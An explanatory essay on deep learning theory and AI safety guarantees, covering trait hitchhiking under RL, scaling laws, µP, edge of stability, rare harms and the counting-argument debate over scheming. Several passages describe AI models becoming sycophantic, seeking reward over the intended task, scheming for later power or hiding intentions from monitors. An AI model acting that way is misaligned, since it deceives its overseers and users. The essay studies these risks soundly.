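Why would reinforcement learning spread a trait that nobody rewards? Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Give every possible answer a score s for some trait, such as 1 if it agrees with the user's suggestion and 0 if it does not. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that answer. The average trait level before the step is the mean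 of s, and afterwards it is the mean of ω × s, with both means taken over the old model's answers. Since ω averages 1, the difference between them is a covariance:

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes each of these 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely. The covariance between agreement and these multipliers is 0.04, so the share of agreeing answers rises by 4 percentage points, to 24%. This can happen even if the grader rewarded only correct answers, because agreement spreads along with correctness when agreeing answers are correct more often than the others. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

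They tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The changes calculated from the equation closely tracked the measured ones.

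This success is less impressive than it sounds because the equation, like the bias-variance formula, is an identity and must hold apart from sampling error. Calculating ω also requires the models from both before and after the training step, so the equation explains a change that has already happened and does not forecast later ones. It can describe behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, but only if researchers choose those inputs and sample answers to them. Behaviour that does not appear in the sample contributes nothing to the estimate, so a rare and dangerous behaviour could spread for some time before it affected the estimate.

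Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to identify which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report verifying the framework across different training pipelines and models.

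*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to give the intuition for the prediction about variety. Training reinforces a trick that works in one environment mainly in that environment, but it can reinforce the habit of asking what the grader wants in every environment. If each environment passes on 5% of its effect to every other, 100 others together contribute five times as much as the environment itself. In the model, even a habit that is very rare at first comes to dominate if the training is varied enough. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local tricks do. The author calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them.

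The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but do not test it, because the later checkpoints had more training rather than the same amount of more varied training. A direct test would compare runs that use the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments.

Other theories make predictions that an experiment could more easily refute. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple strategies that fall far short of the best possible reward to complex ones that come close. The paper's experiments confirmed this in a gridworld, a small artificial environment made of squares, where sudden improvements coincided with jumps in a measure of complexity.

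*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that, in 13 language models, the most important part of the change in parameters grew linearly during training. Models extrapolated from early checkpoints kept more than 96% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Developers might use this to build a rough copy of a future model and test it for unwanted traits, but the copy may not share the future model's rarer behaviours even if it reasons almost as well.

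### Why a missing theory is harder to allow for

With double descent, people had drawn a false prediction from correct mathematics and could later find the faulty step in their reasoning. The standard bounds had never addressed what a model does on unrelated prompts, so emergent misalignment and subliminal learning revealed no such error. Those experiments instead contradicted the informal assumptions that narrow training has narrow effects and that data with no visible trace of a trait cannot pass it on.

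Researchers had at least argued informally about reward-seeking. Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023 discussed how training might produce models that care about their reward instead of the intended task. Researchers can use such arguments to decide what to look for, but not to predict how often a given model will break a promise.

These surprises mostly reflect the absence of a theory. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, similarly thinks it likely that researchers lack the right concepts for describing language models and that this holds back alignment research. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for theoretical advances as well as testing.

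A safety case can include a margin for error when it relies on a theory that has been wrong before. If a forecasting method has usually missed by 4 percentage points, for example, the margin could be 10. Where no theory exists, there is no prediction to add a margin to and no record of past errors from which to set its size.

Suppose a software company takes a chatbot that has passed its safety tests and fine-tunes it on the company's own code. The new version does very well on held-out code, and a bound confirms that this was not luck. The safety case also includes the claim that the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but the evidence for that claim comes from the earlier version, and no theorem shows that it applies to the new one. The company therefore has to repeat the general safety tests, even though the fine-tuning had nothing to do with safety. If another model wrote some of the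 training data, the safety case should name that model and state whether it shares a starting point with the chatbot, since inspecting the data may reveal nothing. If the company used reinforcement learning, it should also test whether the chatbot stays honest when given evidence that the grader rewards something other than honesty.

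## Where theory has predicted deep learning correctly

Researchers have also made correct predictions about deep networks, some accurate to within a fraction of a percent. The clearest examples concern how loss falls as a model grows, how to choose the learning rate for a wide network, and what path the parameters take during training.

### Scaling laws

Within a family of similar models, the loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers spend more compute on training. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how to extrapolate this curve with a formula of the form

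L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ),

where C is the training compute and E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The second term is the excess loss. K sets its size, and the exponent γ determines how fast it shrinks. Researchers find all three constants by fitting the formula to small pilot runs.

Suppose a developer has trained three pilot models and wants to forecast the loss of a model trained with 100 times as much compute as the largest of them.

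| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Excess above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (measured) | 3.80 | 1.80 |
| 10¹⁹ (measured) | 3.20 | 1.20 |
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| 10²¹ (forecast) | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| 10²² (forecast) | 2.36 | 0.36 |

1. The loss fell by 0.60 and then by 0.40. The floor cancels out of these differences, so each tenfold increase in compute divides the excess by 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. This makes γ about 0.18.
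2. If the first model's excess is e, then e − e/1.5 = 0.60. So e is 1.80, and the floor is 3.80 − 1.80 = 2.00.
3. The third model's excess is 0.80. Dividing it by 1.5 twice gives 0.36, so the forecast at 10²² FLOPs is 2.36.

If the second model had scored 3.19 instead of 3.20, perhaps because of a different random seed, the same steps would put the floor at 2.11 and the forecast at 2.39. An error of 0.01 in one pilot run moves the forecast by almost 0.04. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* therefore recommends repeating runs with several seeds and checking the curve against pilot runs left out of the fit. Even then, the forecast becomes less certain the further it extrapolates, and a change in the data or the training method can change the curve.

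Researchers often treat model size and data separately. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) uses a formula from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Every token passes through the whole network, so compute is proportional to N × D. Suppose α and β are both 0.3. The best use of ten times the compute is then about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data, which divides each excess term by 3.2^0.3, or about 1.41. That corresponds to a γ of 0.15, half of either exponent. In general, γ is αβ/(α+β) when developers balance size and data in the best way.

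Marin, a community that trains and publishes open models, publicly tested a forecast of this kind. Its *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in the Delphi series, reports that the team forecast the final loss of the largest model in the series and registered the forecast in advance. That largest model has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOPs to train, 300 times the compute used for the forecast. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a second forecast, a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. The actual loss was lower, which is good for the developer but still a forecasting error.

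Scaling laws have also made accurate predictions outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) studies networks that learn from jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. It fits a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute, then tests the law on five more models, trained afterward with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most.

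Other forecasts have gone less well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that relying on small experiments caused discrepancies between the two best-known studies of scaling laws in language models. It also cites a literature survey that found published estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. Successful forecasts are also more likely to be published. Registering a forecast in advance, as Marin did, guards against this bias because a miss would also be public.

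These laws are curves fitted to experimental results and have not been proved. Simon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Most explanations are based on structure in the data, such as its effective number of dimensions, but the architecture and training method may matter too. No theory can reliably predict the exponents for realistic models.

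*thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, argues that calculating such an exponent from theory would be worthwhile. Its exact value matters little in itself, but it depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together, so a theory that got it right would probably have the right concepts. The calculation might also test the idea that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps, with the model abruptly learning something specific at each one. Without a derivation, developers have no principled way to tell how far a law will hold and can only check it against more training runs.

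### Choosing a learning rate for a wider network

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose and training does not adjust. Developers can try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but not on their largest one. Under the usual set-up, the best rate for a narrow network is too high for a wide one.

We can see why with a simplified calculation for a neuron that receives n inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplies each input by a weight, and adds up the results.

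1. At the start, the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about 1 at any width.
2. One step of the Adam training method moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η. The moves all push the sum in the same direction, so they do not cancel, and the sum changes by about n × η.
3. With 1,000 inputs and η = 0.001, the sum changes by about 1. With 10,000 inputs and the same η, it changes by about 10, which swamps its starting value.
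4. Cutting η to 0.0001 brings the change back to 1.

The learning rate for this layer should therefore be inversely proportional to the width. Other layers need other rules, and Greg Yang and colleagues derived a complete set called maximal update parameterization, or µP. In µP, the learning rate is η = η₀ × width^c, and the theory supplies the power c. The developer only has to find η₀, and can do that on a small model.

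Yang obtained the rules by studying networks as their width goes to infinity. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* traces this approach to 1994, when Radford Neal showed that an infinitely wide random network with one hidden layer is a Gaussian process. By 2018 other researchers had extended the result to deep networks and worked out how infinitely wide networks train. In their version of the limit, each parameter barely moves, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then behaves like linear regression on a fixed set of features, which theorists can solve and whose test error they can predict accurately. But real networks change their internal features to suit the data, which often lets them learn more from the same data.

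A second way of taking the infinite-width limit lets the features change during training. It divides the network's output by the width rather than by the square root of the width, so the parameters must move further to have the same effect. Several groups worked this out in 2018, at first only for networks with one hidden layer. Yang's framework covered deep networks and showed that any scaling that neither explodes nor becomes trivial leads to one of these two kinds of behaviour. µP leads to the kind in which features change.

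Experiments supported the prediction. Yang and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on the same text. Under the standard set-up, the best learning rate fell as the width grew. Under µP it stayed nearly constant, so a rate tuned on a narrow model was close to the best for a wide one. The Delphi recipe uses a related rule, with a correction for longer training. Using it probably helped Marin's forecast, since a scaling law is hard to fit when some models are badly tuned.

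The mathematics alone does not explain how well the method works. Developers cannot learn from a result about infinite width how wide a real network has to be for the result to apply, and Simon and colleagues point out that practical networks are much narrower, relative to the amount of data, than the theory assumes. The method is useful only if the best learning rate stabilizes quickly as networks widen, and later studies give evidence that it does.

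### Training at the edge of stability

A learning rate can also be too high for the curvature of the loss. Sharpness here means the curvature of the training loss in the direction where it curves most. For a single parameter x with loss ½ax², the sharpness is a and the slope is ax. A step of gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times the slope, so x becomes (1 − ηa)x.

If the sharpness a is below 2/η, the multiplier lies between −1 and 1 and x shrinks towards the minimum. Above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 15, the multiplier is −0.5, and x goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25. At 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and x goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25.

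This calculation suggests keeping the sharpness safely below 2/η. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of three kinds of network as they trained on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every step. Whatever the learning rate, the sharpness climbed to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it, but the networks kept learning. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

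The calculation is correct for a loss with constant curvature, but the curvature of a network's loss changes as the parameters move. Adding a second parameter, y, shows how this can keep training stable. If the sharpness a(y) depends on y, the loss is ½a(y)x² and its slope in the y direction is ½a′(y)x², where a′(y) is the rate at which the sharpness changes with y. This slope is negligible while x is close to zero. When x swings widely, x² is large on both sides of the minimum, so each step pushes y towards lower sharpness. Once the sharpness drops below the limit, the swings shrink, and whatever made the sharpness rise before can raise it again.

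In 2022, Damian and colleagues worked out this self-correction for a general loss. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues showed that a realistic network's path swings rapidly around a smooth curve, and that this curve follows gradient descent with tiny steps and an added penalty on curvature. According to Simon and colleagues, the predicted paths closely match the measured ones. These predictions are more detailed than a scaling law because they describe how the parameters themselves move.

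Experimenters found the edge of stability before theorists explained it, but the explanation is good enough to predict new runs. The full theory covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas developers train large models on small random batches. No one has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks, although theorists have proved that it does in deep linear networks, which are a simplified kind.

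How sharpness affects performance on new data is also unclear. In the comparison of more than 40 generalization measures, sharpness predicted the generalization gap best on average, but *thoughts on learning mechanics* suggests that it may only stand in for some deeper property of the trained network.

### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which appeared in April 2026, Simon and colleagues argue that such results are the beginnings of a general theory. They call it learning mechanics because, like mechanics in physics, it would describe how a system moves under known forces. Every parameter, training example and update rule is open to inspection, so in their view the obstacle is complexity and not secrecy. They offer five lines of evidence:

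- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Deep linear networks, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks often show a similar preference for simple patterns.
- Limits such as infinite width make large networks easier to analyse and still tell researchers something about finite ones.
- Simple laws describe some overall quantities, including loss and sharpness.
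- Theorists have begun to separate the effects of different hyperparameters, as µP does for width and learning rate.
- Very different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures, for instance, produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise.

Simon and colleagues also answer critics who say that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's success is recent, that it has given researchers much more to measure, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They concede that a theory of whole language models is a long way off but expect "local theories" of parts of the process to be useful sooner, as µP has been. They want theories of both the data and the learning process, while some critics think that the data, not the learning process, explains deep learning's success.

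Another objection is that a theory of parameters is too fine-grained to describe what a model does. Simon and colleagues compare their own work to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities and goals to psychology. They think researchers need all three. They also argue that even if AI systems soon produce the theory themselves, people will need one they can understand to oversee those systems.

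They list ten open questions that they expect the field to answer within a decade. These include whether theorists can calculate scaling exponents in advance, what a theory of natural data would look like, whether training minimizes some measure of complexity, and whether finite networks are best understood as approximations to infinite ones. That last idea would be wrong if a network's finite size turned out to bring some general benefit available in no other way. Several of these questions bear directly on the failures of the older theory. For example, an answer to the one about complexity might provide a proof that training will find a compressible network, which the compression bounds lack.

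*Quick Paper Review*, a response published online soon afterwards, accepts that there will be some theory of deep learning but doubts that it will be broad or useful. It objects that most of the work explains facts people already knew. It treats µP as the main exception, but argues that experiments or a toy model could have led to the same rules. The reviewer also reports hearing from engineers that academic theory of this kind has not helped them with large language models. The most important criticism for safety is that learning mechanics does not try to discover what algorithm a particular network has learned, so it cannot be used to audit that network rigorously.

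Three days later the reviewer partly relented, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had read more of the infinite-width work and learned that µP came from a research tradition that had built up results over years and made predictions that experiments could have refuted, not from one brilliant person working in isolation. The reviewer still thought the theory had not solved the central puzzle of why large networks generalize, and agreed with a commenter that µP by itself has little to do with safety.

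The second verdict seems fairer, because both the learning-rate rule and the account of training at the edge of stability made testable predictions that turned out to be correct. But a developer can't use either to determine whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

### Accurate averages and rare harms

Simon and colleagues say the work they describe emphasizes "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds" and mostly concerns coarse aggregate quantities. This is a sensible choice for a science. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule, because the details average out. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* adds that other physical properties, such as fracture strength, can depend heavily on the details of the particular sample. Many safety claims are closer to claims about fracture, because they can depend on the details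 of a particular model.

Generalization bounds are too loose to reveal rare harms, but even a very accurate measure of average loss may not reveal them. Suppose one request in a million asks for something dangerous in an unusual way, and the right response is to refuse. The loss on a request, like next-token loss, is the negative logarithm of the right response's probability. Two models perform identically on all other requests, with an average loss of 2.3. On the unusual ones, model A almost always refuses and model B almost never does.

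| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusing an unusual request | 99.9% | 1% |
| Loss on an unusual request | 0.001 | 4.6 |
| Average loss over all requests | 2.2999977 | 2.3000023 |
| Harmful answers per billion requests | 1 | 990 |

Model B does almost a thousand times as much harm, yet the models' average losses differ by less than 0.000005. A forecast as accurate as Marin's, within 0.2%, could be off by 0.0046, which is about a thousand times that difference. If one request in a thousand were of the unusual kind, the difference in their losses would only just equal the forecast's margin of error, and Model B would be giving about a million harmful answers per billion requests.

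Two models with exactly the same average loss can have very different rates of harm, because a slight improvement on ordinary requests could offset the whole effect of harmful answers on the average. A more precise forecast of average loss would therefore not be enough to predict how often a model gives harmful answers.

A developer could instead try to fit a scaling law to the rate of harm itself, but this requires observing the harm in the pilot models. If the rate is one harmful answer per million requests, estimating it to within about 10% takes roughly 100 harmful answers, and so about 100 million requests, for each pilot model. Those requests would also have to resemble the ones the final model will receive. Moreover, the theory does not establish that a rate of harm follows a power law. Some researchers hope to estimate such rates from a network's structure instead of from samples.

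Accurate forecasts of loss can still help a developer notice problems. If a training run departs from a forecast with a good record, something about the data, the code or the training method has probably changed, and the developer can investigate before relying on the model. µP may also make experiments on small models a better guide to large ones, because it keeps badly scaled learning rates from creating differences between them. Developers would have to test separately whether rare behaviours carry over from small models as well as learning rates do.

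## Does a record of failed predictions discredit future guarantees?

Theorists have predicted some facts about deep networks very accurately and others badly or not at all. The failures suggest an argument against relying on theory for safety:

1. Learning theory has repeatedly given people wrong expectations about deep networks, or no expectations.
2. Safety guarantees rest on theory of the same kind.
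3. A kind of theory that has often failed will go on failing about as often.
4. Therefore such guarantees deserve little confidence.

People judge surgeons and weather forecasters by their past failures, and they are often right to. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about deep learning theory, write that present understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. Whether the theory's failed predictions discredit a particular guarantee depends on what exactly failed and whether the guarantee relies on it.

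### What failed

The table sorts the cases by what went wrong. A rule of thumb counts as stretched if people applied a result beyond what they had proved.

| Surprise | What theorists had beforehand | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that can memorize random labels still generalize | Correct bounds that allow any error rate | True but uninformative theorem |
| Grokking | Correct bounds whose inputs barely change while test accuracy jumps | True but uninformative theorem |
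| Test error falls a second time as models grow | A variance formula for smaller linear models, and bounds that rise with model size | Rule of thumb stretched past its theorem |
| Training succeeds at the edge of stability | A calculation for losses with constant curvature | Rule of thumb stretched past its theorem |
| Networks with many layers learn complex tasks | A proof that shallow networks cannot represent some functions | Rule of thumb stretched past its theorem |
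| Some abilities appear abruptly with scale | Results about average error only | Missing theory |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code changes unrelated behaviour | Results about inputs like the training data only | Missing theory |
| Number sequences pass on a trait | Nothing specific | Missing theory |

None of these experiments refuted a theorem. The rules stretched beyond what the theorems proved probably did the most damage, because people acted on them. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) recount how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that shallow neural networks could not handle complex tasks, which led two generations of researchers to avoid neural networks in general. Minsky once asked a presenter why an intelligent young man would waste time on neural networks, and called them "an idea with no future." Leech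 and colleagues also blame a misapplication of statistical learning theory for keeping the field on small models. The cost of computation, which had to fall by a factor of trillions, was another obstacle.

*Deep learning* (2021), a survey by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, says that overfitted models that predict well appear to contradict "accepted statistical wisdom". It adds that many people use "overfitting" to mean both fitting the data too closely and predicting poorly, which makes it hard to notice that a model can do the first without the second.

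Wilson gives an example of how such a rule gets into a textbook. Christopher Bishop's standard 2006 textbook used a Bayesian score to compare polynomials of different sizes, and one of intermediate size scored highest, which seemed to confirm that large models overfit. But the example assumed that the coefficients of high powers were as likely to be large as those of low powers. If Bishop had assumed that high-power coefficients were probably small, a polynomial of any size could have scored highest. The calculation was correct, but the general lesson came from an assumption that readers could easily overlook.

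### A sample made of surprises

The failures in the table are famous because they were surprising, while routine successes, such as a test-set estimate that was about right, rarely get a paper. Readers therefore can't work out from the table how often learning theory's predictions fail. Eight failures would be a rate of 2% if people had drawn 400 predictions from the theory and 50% if they had drawn 16, but the list of famous failures would be the same in both cases.

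Several failures may also come from one mistake. Wilson explains the memorization results, double descent and the success of overparameterized models by one tendency: training tends to find the simpler solutions among those that fit the data. Anyone who overlooked this tendency would have been wrong about all three, so these failures are not independent evidence against theory.

Not every theorist made the mistake. Wilson quotes David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. A critic who treats learning theory as having a single record has to decide whether that record includes MacKay's work.

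But the record is also biased in theory's favour. Researchers are more likely to publish successful forecasts, and an explanation devised after the experiment can hardly fail to fit it. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimate that researchers now understand about 95% of double descent. That is impressive, but the understanding came after the experiments. The notes still list as open the question of when overfitting does harm in settings other than least squares. A fair record would consist of predictions that people wrote down in advance, including the dull ones. Marin keeps such a record for its loss forecasts, but there is no comparable record for AI safety guarantees.

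### What a guarantee shares with the failed predictions

To judge whether failed predictions discredit a guarantee, it is more useful to look for assumptions they share with it than to treat all theory about machine learning as one kind. That category is too broad, since a proof about random sampling has little in common with a conjecture about what makes a model honest.

Many of those predictions depended on an assumption about which solution training would find. People who expected large networks to overfit assumed that training would pick a typical function among those that fit the data, and such a function is useless on new examples. People who expected narrow fine-tuning to have narrow effects assumed that training would change only what the examples required.

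To check a guarantee for this weakness, suppose that training finds a solution nobody expected, and see whether the proof still works.

- **A filter for dangerous requests, tested on 10,000 random requests.** The proof still works, because it makes no use of how the filter came to be the way it is.
- **A compression bound for a finished language model.** The proof still works. The unexpected solution may compress badly, but then the bound comes out vacuous and the developer can see that it is useless.
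- **A proof that training will produce an honest model, given enough data.** This fails unless the proof also shows that training avoids every dishonest solution that fits the data equally well.
- **A claim that a chatbot will still refuse dangerous requests after fine-tuning on company code.** This fails, because it was never more than an assumption about what fine-tuning leaves alone.

So the record of failure counts against the claims about the honest model and the fine-tuned chatbot, but hardly against the other two. Those can still fail for other reasons. The random-label and double descent experiments used test images from the same source as the training images, so their results are no evidence about whether the data people give a system will resemble its training data. It often doesn't, and that would be true even if a theory had predicted double descent perfectly.

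All four do resemble the failures in one way, which is that someone has to infer the claim that matters from what the theorem concludes. Minsky and Papert's proof was sound, but other people drew the wrong conclusion from it about deeper networks. Every safety case that includes a theorem relies on a similar inference.

### Arguing from the history of science

Philosophers have long debated whether the failures of past theories discredit present ones. Hilary Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with a list of theories that were successful in their day but described things that do not exist. Those things include phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release), caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether (which was supposed to carry light).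 Laudan guessed that for every successful old theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones that do not. The pessimistic induction is the resulting argument that today's successful theories are probably false because most successful theories of the past were.

People made bad predictions about deep networks from true theorems, unlike the chemists who made good predictions from the false theory of phlogiston. No experiment will refute Hoeffding's inequality the way the discovery of oxygen refuted phlogiston.

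The pessimistic induction applies to the empirical premises that a guarantee may need, such as "training prefers simple solutions", because the main reason to believe them is that they have worked so far. Laudan points out that structural geology was successful between about 1920 and 1960, although geologists were mistaken about the basic mechanisms and denied that continents move sideways. A false premise can work well for questions similar to those it has already been used to answer, but it may fail in new conditions, where a safety guarantee often needs its premises to hold.

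Some of Putnam's allies answered that the induction applies only to immature sciences. Defenders of deep learning theory can reply similarly, since its subject is young. Laudan objected that philosophers usually defined a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which made the reply nearly true by definition. He also objected that some of the failed ether theories came from nineteenth-century mathematical physics, which Putnam accepted as mature. Anyone who now says that learning theory is mature should be able to say how we could have recognized this before its latest successes.

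A better reply comes from the philosopher Peter Lewis, who argued in 2001 that a long list of successful but false theories does not show that success is a poor guide to truth. A low base rate of true theories could also produce such a list. Suppose scientists once had 1,000 theories, of which 10 were true, and that all the true ones and 6% of the false ones were successful. That makes 10 true successes and about 59 false ones, which is close to Laudan's ratio, even though 94% of the false theories were unsuccessful. If half of 1,000 present theories are true and the same success rates hold, 500 true theories and 30 false ones are successful, so a successful theory has a 94% chance of being true. For AI guarantees, we would want to know how often a guarantee that passes every check later fails, but nobody has enough cases to estimate this.

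Marc Lange argued in 2002 that a few unsettled questions can produce most of a science's discarded theories, because scientists keep replacing their answers to those questions while the rest of the science stays the same. Learning theory fits this pattern well. Researchers have proposed more than 40 measures to explain why networks generalize, and most have done badly in tests, but the mathematics of estimating an error rate from a random sample has not needed replacing. The failures of those measures should not count against a guarantee that depends on the sampling mathematics.

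Other philosophers accept that old theories were false but argue that parts of them deserved trust. John Worrall pointed to mathematical structure, which physicists have often kept after rejecting a theory's account of what the world is made of. For example, they kept Augustin Fresnel's equations for light after they stopped believing in the ether. Critics object that it is easy to pick out the trustworthy parts once the rest has failed. Learning theory avoids this problem because readers can see in advance which parts are proved and under what conditions. Anyone who read the conditions of Breiman and Freedman's variance formula could tell that it gave no information about larger models.

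The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford's version of the argument is harder to answer. Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists choose the best of the theories they have thought of, and that they have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later replaced it, even though the later theory would also have fitted the evidence they had. These "unconceived alternatives", as Stanford calls them, are a problem for any safety argument in which the developer lists the ways a model could go wrong and rules them out one by one. Before anyone had reported subliminal learning, a reviewer checking whether a file of number sequences could give a model an obsession with cats would have looked for hidden words, codes and mislabelled examples, found none, and approved the file. The reviewer would probably not have checked whether the model that wrote the numbers had the same starting parameters as the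 model being trained on them. A proof by cases is sound only if the cases cover every possibility, and nobody has a complete list of the ways training can affect a network.

### Which way the errors went

Deep networks have mostly surprised people by doing better than expected. They generalized even where the bounds allowed any error rate, kept improving past the point where they were supposed to overfit, and learned tasks at which smaller versions had failed completely. Part of the reason is that a network always does better than a true but loose upper bound on its error.

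Underestimating a model is harmless when the guarantee is that it will perform a task well enough. If a developer proves that a filter misses at most 3% of dangerous requests and it actually misses 0.5%, the guarantee still holds. But if the guarantee is that a model cannot plan a cyberattack or hide its intentions from a monitor, a model that does better than expected makes the guarantee false, and people may get hurt.

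Minsky and Papert's theorem was also a claim about what networks cannot do. It was true of shallow networks, but it stopped being a good guide to what networks could do once researchers could train deeper ones. A model's failures in testing are a similarly poor guide to its abilities if users can later add tools, better prompts or fine-tuning. To show that the model cannot do something, a developer would need a limit that holds for every set-up a user might try, which the standard bounds do not provide.

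Networks have also done worse than expected. Test error peaks in the middle of the double descent curve, extra data made some models worse, and the network trained on two spheres misclassified points very close to its training examples. Emergent misalignment is hard to classify as better or worse than expected, because the models learned a broader lesson than the examples required, but one that nobody wanted. "Networks do better than theory predicts" is therefore another rule of thumb, and a developer who uses it to excuse a weak argument for competence is relying on it too heavily.

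### The same doubts about predictions of danger

If theory's record counts against reassuring claims, it should also count against alarming ones. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training largely as part of a plan to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and has learned by standard methods from varied, long, real-world tasks. This is a subjective estimate, and it draws partly on what Carlsmith calls the counting argument:

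1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now helps it pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more kinds of high-scoring schemer than of high-scoring non-schemer.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so unless we have some reason to think training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

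Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, and a function that fits the examples may give any answers to the remaining pairs. Among the functions that fit, the share that gets more than half of the other sums right is roughly 1 in 10 to the power 185 million. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly get most new sums wrong, yet such networks do generalize.

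Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. These bad networks usually had parameters close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds, so they were within reach. Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot infer what training will produce by counting the possible outcomes of each kind. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

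The online essay *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line between two points on the circle, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we choose the two end points at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no single answer until we specify how to pick the line. Likewise, the share of schemers among possible AIs depends on what we count.

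Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the parody about overfitting counts functions when it should count the ways of implementing them. Suppose a network's memory holds 8,000 bits. A general rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, and the other 7,000 can be set to anything without affecting the answers, so 2^7,000 settings implement the rule. A table of memorized examples takes 4,000 bits, which leaves 2^4,000 settings to cover all the different ways of answering questions outside the table. The rule therefore has 2^3,000 times as many settings. The weighted generalization bounds give short descriptions more weight for much the same reason. Counting this way, we should expect networks to generalize, so the parody doesn't discredit counting arguments in general.

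In experiments Wilson describes, Chiang and colleagues drew parameters at random until they found a network with low training loss. These networks generalized about as well as ordinarily trained ones. Among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well seem to vastly outnumber those that don't, even though the vast majority of functions that fit the data generalize badly.

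Nobody has made a similar count for schemers. Hubinger would be happy to count the parameter settings of real networks but thinks researchers don't yet understand them well enough. Nora Belrose replied that reasoning about the length of computer programs may not carry over to neural networks at all.

In his own reply, Carlsmith points out a more basic difference between overfitting and scheming. An overfitted network does badly on new examples from the same source, while a schemer does well on them because doing well is part of its plan. The finding that networks generalize therefore rules out routine overfitting but not scheming, unless training favours some property that schemers lack. Simplicity might be that property, but a schemer could have a very simple goal, in which case a preference for simplicity might make scheming more likely. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming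 requires matters more, and this counts against scheming.

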